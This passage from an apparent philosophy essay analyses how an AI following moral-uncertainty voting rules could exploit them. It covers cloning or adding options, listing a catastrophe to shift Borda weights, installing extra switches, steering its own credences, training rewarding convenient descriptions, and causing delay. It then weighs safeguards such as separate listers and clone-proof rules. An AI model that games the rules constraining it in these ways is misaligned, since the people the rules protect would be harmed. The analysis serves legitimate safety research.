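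*Cloning in Elections* examines the special case in which every new candidate closely resembles an existing one. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko imagine a website that asks consumers to vote for their two favourite cameras. Sixty per cent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest prefer Kodak to Nikon to Sony, so everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If the list contains two similar Sony models, the Sony supporters are likely to vote for both, and a Sony wins.

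Cloning is difficult in real elections because suitable candidates are hard to recruit and the recruiter can't control how voters will rank the clones. The paper therefore examines how likely a plan is to succeed if voters rank them at random. In Alice's case, two theories with credence 0.3 each favour giving. If each ranked open and anonymous giving at random, they would disagree half the time, and dividing "give" would then make My Favourite Option select eating out. An AI could succeed more often by looking for two ways of giving that it already knows the theories will rank differently.

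It would also need almost no effort to produce new versions. Elkind and colleagues similarly note that software agents voting on a joint plan can easily produce minor variations of it.

In a third kind of case, candidates decide for themselves whether to run. Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton (2001), in *Strategic Candidacy and Voting Procedures*, prove that if a voting procedure respects unanimity and doesn't just follow one voter, then in some elections a candidate who can't win can still change the winner by entering or leaving. This helps explain why My Favourite Theory did so well on the consistency conditions, since it follows just one theory. The result doesn't apply to expected choiceworthiness either, because that uses more information than rankings.

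The theorem shows that every such procedure is vulnerable in some cases, not that it is vulnerable in most. *Strategic Candidacy Equilibria for Common Voting Rules* (Lang, Maudet and colleagues, 2025) analyses games in which candidates with different aims each decide whether to join or leave, so one candidate's move can offset another's. An AI that writes the whole menu has no opponent whose moves could offset its own.

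### Theories that can't lie

*Computational Analysis of Electoral Control in Single- and Multiwinner Elections* distinguishes three ways to influence a vote. In manipulation, voters cast dishonest ballots. In bribery, an outsider spends money to change votes. In control, the chair alters the structure of the election, for example by adding or removing candidates. MacAskill and colleagues dismissed the worry about tactical voting because theories can't cast dishonest ballots, and an agent who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself. This reply covers only manipulation. An agent can still exercise control by choosing which options the theories rank.

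An agent could also influence its own credences, which is a counterpart to bribery. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) discusses agents that learn their values from information they receive. A sufficiently intelligent one could predict what morally relevant information each of its actions would bring, and choose actions that lead to the values it prefers. For example, an AI that updated its moral credences by asking people questions could choose whom to ask. Influencing its credences in this way would get around even a rule completely independent of the menu.

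The remark about self-deception also assumes that the agent follows the rule for her own sake. Sophie wants to know what she should do, so she gains nothing by dividing the switch in two until she gets the answer she likes. Designers would give an AI the rule to protect other people from what it might otherwise do in pursuit of its goal. If the AI got around the rule, those people would be the ones harmed.

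### Is the menu the problem?

The first step of the argument is much weaker if the AI maximises expected choiceworthiness. When theories share a scale and give every act a fixed value, adding a second way to flick the switch or a million worse versions of B doesn't change the score of any existing option.

The AI could still change the verdict by leaving out its best option, which would make the second best permissible. It could also merge options. In the case of the injured stranger, if the AI listed only "drive" and "call an ambulance", the rule would permit it to drive even if it chose at random how to drive, with a 10% chance of driving recklessly. If it listed careful and reckless driving separately, the rule would permit only careful driving.

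Expected choiceworthiness also requires a common scale. When some theories only rank options, MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest treating those theories' Borda scores as if they had the same variance as the other theories' choiceworthiness, and choosing the option with the highest credence-weighted total. The verdict then depends on the menu again, even if the agent has very little credence in the theories that only rank options.

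Suppose the AI has credence 0.99 in a theory that rates A at 10 and B at 0, and credence 0.01 in an ordinal theory that ranks B above A. With only these options, A wins easily. Now the AI adds a third option, a catastrophe that the first theory rates at −2,000 and the second also ranks last. The results below assume that the three options have equal sizes.

| Theory | Credence | Lead after rescaling | Credence × lead |
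|---|---|---|---|
| Interval-scale, favours A | 0.99 | 0.0106 | 0.0105 |
| Ordinal, favours B | 0.01 | 1.22 | 0.0122 |

B ranks highest, even though the AI is 99% confident that A is better. The AI was never going to cause the catastrophe, but the catastrophe accounts for almost all of the first theory's variance, so that theory has hardly any influence on the choice between A and B. A superintelligence could presumably always find a catastrophe to list.

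The second step is that the AI writes its own list of options. People could write the list instead, but then the AI could use only plans that people had thought of, and we would lose much of the benefit of a superintelligence. We could also count each of the AI's built-in commands as one option, much as Schwarz proposes for a robot. But an AI that can redesign its own software or hardware can give itself more commands and therefore more options.

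A superintelligence can also change which options it has. If it can't get the verdict it wants by describing one switch in two ways, it could install a second switch. In Tarsney's master button case, it could install the thousand separate buttons and then ignore them. Requiring it to describe its options accurately would not prevent this, because the added options would be real.

### Why an AI would exploit the rule

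The third step applies only to Bostrom's less demanding proposal, which separates what the AI wants from what it may do. Unlike an AI whose sole goal is to do what is morally right, this AI has another goal that a convenient description of its options could serve.

People's extrapolated wishes and the moral limit often won't conflict. Grace suggests that if people care about objective morality, an AI that followed their extrapolated wishes would care about it too. The limit makes a difference only when people would, on reflection, still prefer something impermissible. Bostrom, for example, would be inclined to keep the Milky Way for humanity even if hedonistic utilitarianism were true and made this impermissible. In such cases, the AI's goal would give it a reason to describe its options in a way that makes the forbidden act permissible.

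An AI that cared about the purpose of the rule would have no reason to exploit it, since getting a forbidden act past the rule would defeat that purpose. Bostrom's instruction to follow the intended meaning is meant to produce such an AI. Grace cites Alexander Kruel, who thinks that a very capable AI would probably do what people mean, because it could hardly become so capable without doing what its designers intended in countless other ways. For example, he thinks it very unlikely that an AI pilot would fly without crashing but keep going to the wrong places. Grace disagrees, since a system could be very good at flying planes but very bad at choosing destinations.

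She also doubts that a person always means something specific by a vague command. This seems right about permissibility. Someone who tells an AI to do only what is permissible surely doesn't mean that five people should die because a switch moves in two directions. But they may never have considered whether giving openly and giving anonymously are one option or two, or what size to give the option of pushing a man off a bridge. An AI that followed their meaning as closely as possible would still have to settle these questions, and its goal could influence its answers.

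Training could also favour convenient descriptions without giving the AI any intention to exploit the rule. Suppose an AI in training sometimes lists one way to flick the switch and sometimes two. Its trainers reward it when the trains run on time and penalise it for doing anything the rule forbids, given the AI's own list. When it lists one way, the rule requires it to divert the train and it loses the reward for punctuality, but when it lists two, it may do nothing and get the reward. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so the AI would come to list two ways. It would not need to know why this worked, and an investigator looking for a plan to evade the rule might not find one.

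The evidence for the four steps is uneven. People have influenced elections by changing the list of candidates, as Tideman did at school. *Cloning in Elections* cites a 2010 report about a Republican operative who recruited homeless people to stand as Green Party candidates and admitted that they might take votes from Democrats. The Paris and trolley experiments showed that the mix of options can change the behaviour of small artificial systems. But the researchers chose the options in both experiments, and neither tested whether an AI would learn to describe its own options in a way that served its goal. That part of the case still rests on argument alone.

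### Fixing the description

The most direct safeguard is to require the AI always to use the most specific description of its options, as maximalists do. But under the Borda rule, the verdict would still depend on the number of ways to push the man, which is arbitrary.

The list would also be too long to evaluate under any rule. A plan with 20 steps and ten alternatives at each step has 10²⁰ versions, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would take more than 3,000 years. A superintelligence might be far faster, but every extra step would make the list ten times longer. The AI would therefore have to discard most of its options without examining them, and it could influence the verdict through what it kept, even unintentionally. If it searched for plans that served its goal, the list would contain many variations of those plans and few alternatives to them.

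This kind of pruning does the least damage under expected choiceworthiness. If the AI has left out a better option, anyone who finds it can show that the verdict was wrong. Under the Borda rule, a critic who finds a missing option can show that adding it changes the result, but the AI can reply that adding another option would change it back.

### A separate lister

We could have a different system write the list, without telling it the AI's goal. That would remove the motive to rig the list, but an impartial list can still be arbitrary. If the lister happens to include two ways to flick the switch, five people die, just as they would if the AI had included both on purpose.

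The lister would also have to know what the AI can do. A lister less capable than the AI would miss the plans that only a superintelligence could think of. It could ask the AI about them, but then the AI could choose which ones to mention. If the lister was as capable as the AI, we would need to make sure that it had no goal of its own that the list could serve. And the AI could still install a second switch before the lister started work.

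### Rules that ignore clones

A clone-proof rule, such as ranked pairs or the Schulze method, would prevent the simplest tricks, although in the trolley case it would always let the five die. It also doesn't help when some theory ranks another option between two versions of an act. Alice came across anonymous giving by chance, and adding it as an option changed the verdict to eating out. An AI that wanted to keep the money could search for a version of giving that had this effect, and in a close case a theory with very little credence would be enough to change the verdict.

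### Every reasonable description

The most cautious safeguard is to permit an act only if it would be permissible under every reasonable description of the options. The AI would then gain nothing by finding one description that favors the act.

Requiring an act to be permissible under every reasonable description of the options may rule out every act. In the trolley case, the Borda rule permits a different act once the list contains a second flick, so if both lists are reasonable descriptions, no act meets the requirement. The every-theory rule has the same defect, since there may be no act that every theory permits.

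Expected choiceworthiness doesn't always avoid this result. With a 70% chance of careful driving, only calling an ambulance is permissible on the merged list for the injured stranger, and only driving carefully is permissible on the divided list, so no act is permissible on both. The merged list is plausibly unreasonable here, because it leaves out a difference that matters on one of the theories. But we can't always insist on listing every difference that matters on some theory, as we saw with Sophie's one-in-a-million theory about leftward movements.

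Relaxing the requirement brings back the earlier problems. If an act had to pass under only one reasonable description, the AI could flick the switch or do nothing, whichever suited its goal. If an act had to pass under most of them, we would have to count the descriptions or decide how much weight to give each, which is as hard as deciding the sizes of options.

The requirement might work better as a warning than as a rule. When an act passes under some descriptions and fails under others, the AI could stop and ask people what to do. But the people on the track may not have time to wait for an answer. An AI whose goal was better served by delay could also cause one whenever it liked, by finding one more reasonable description that changed the verdict.
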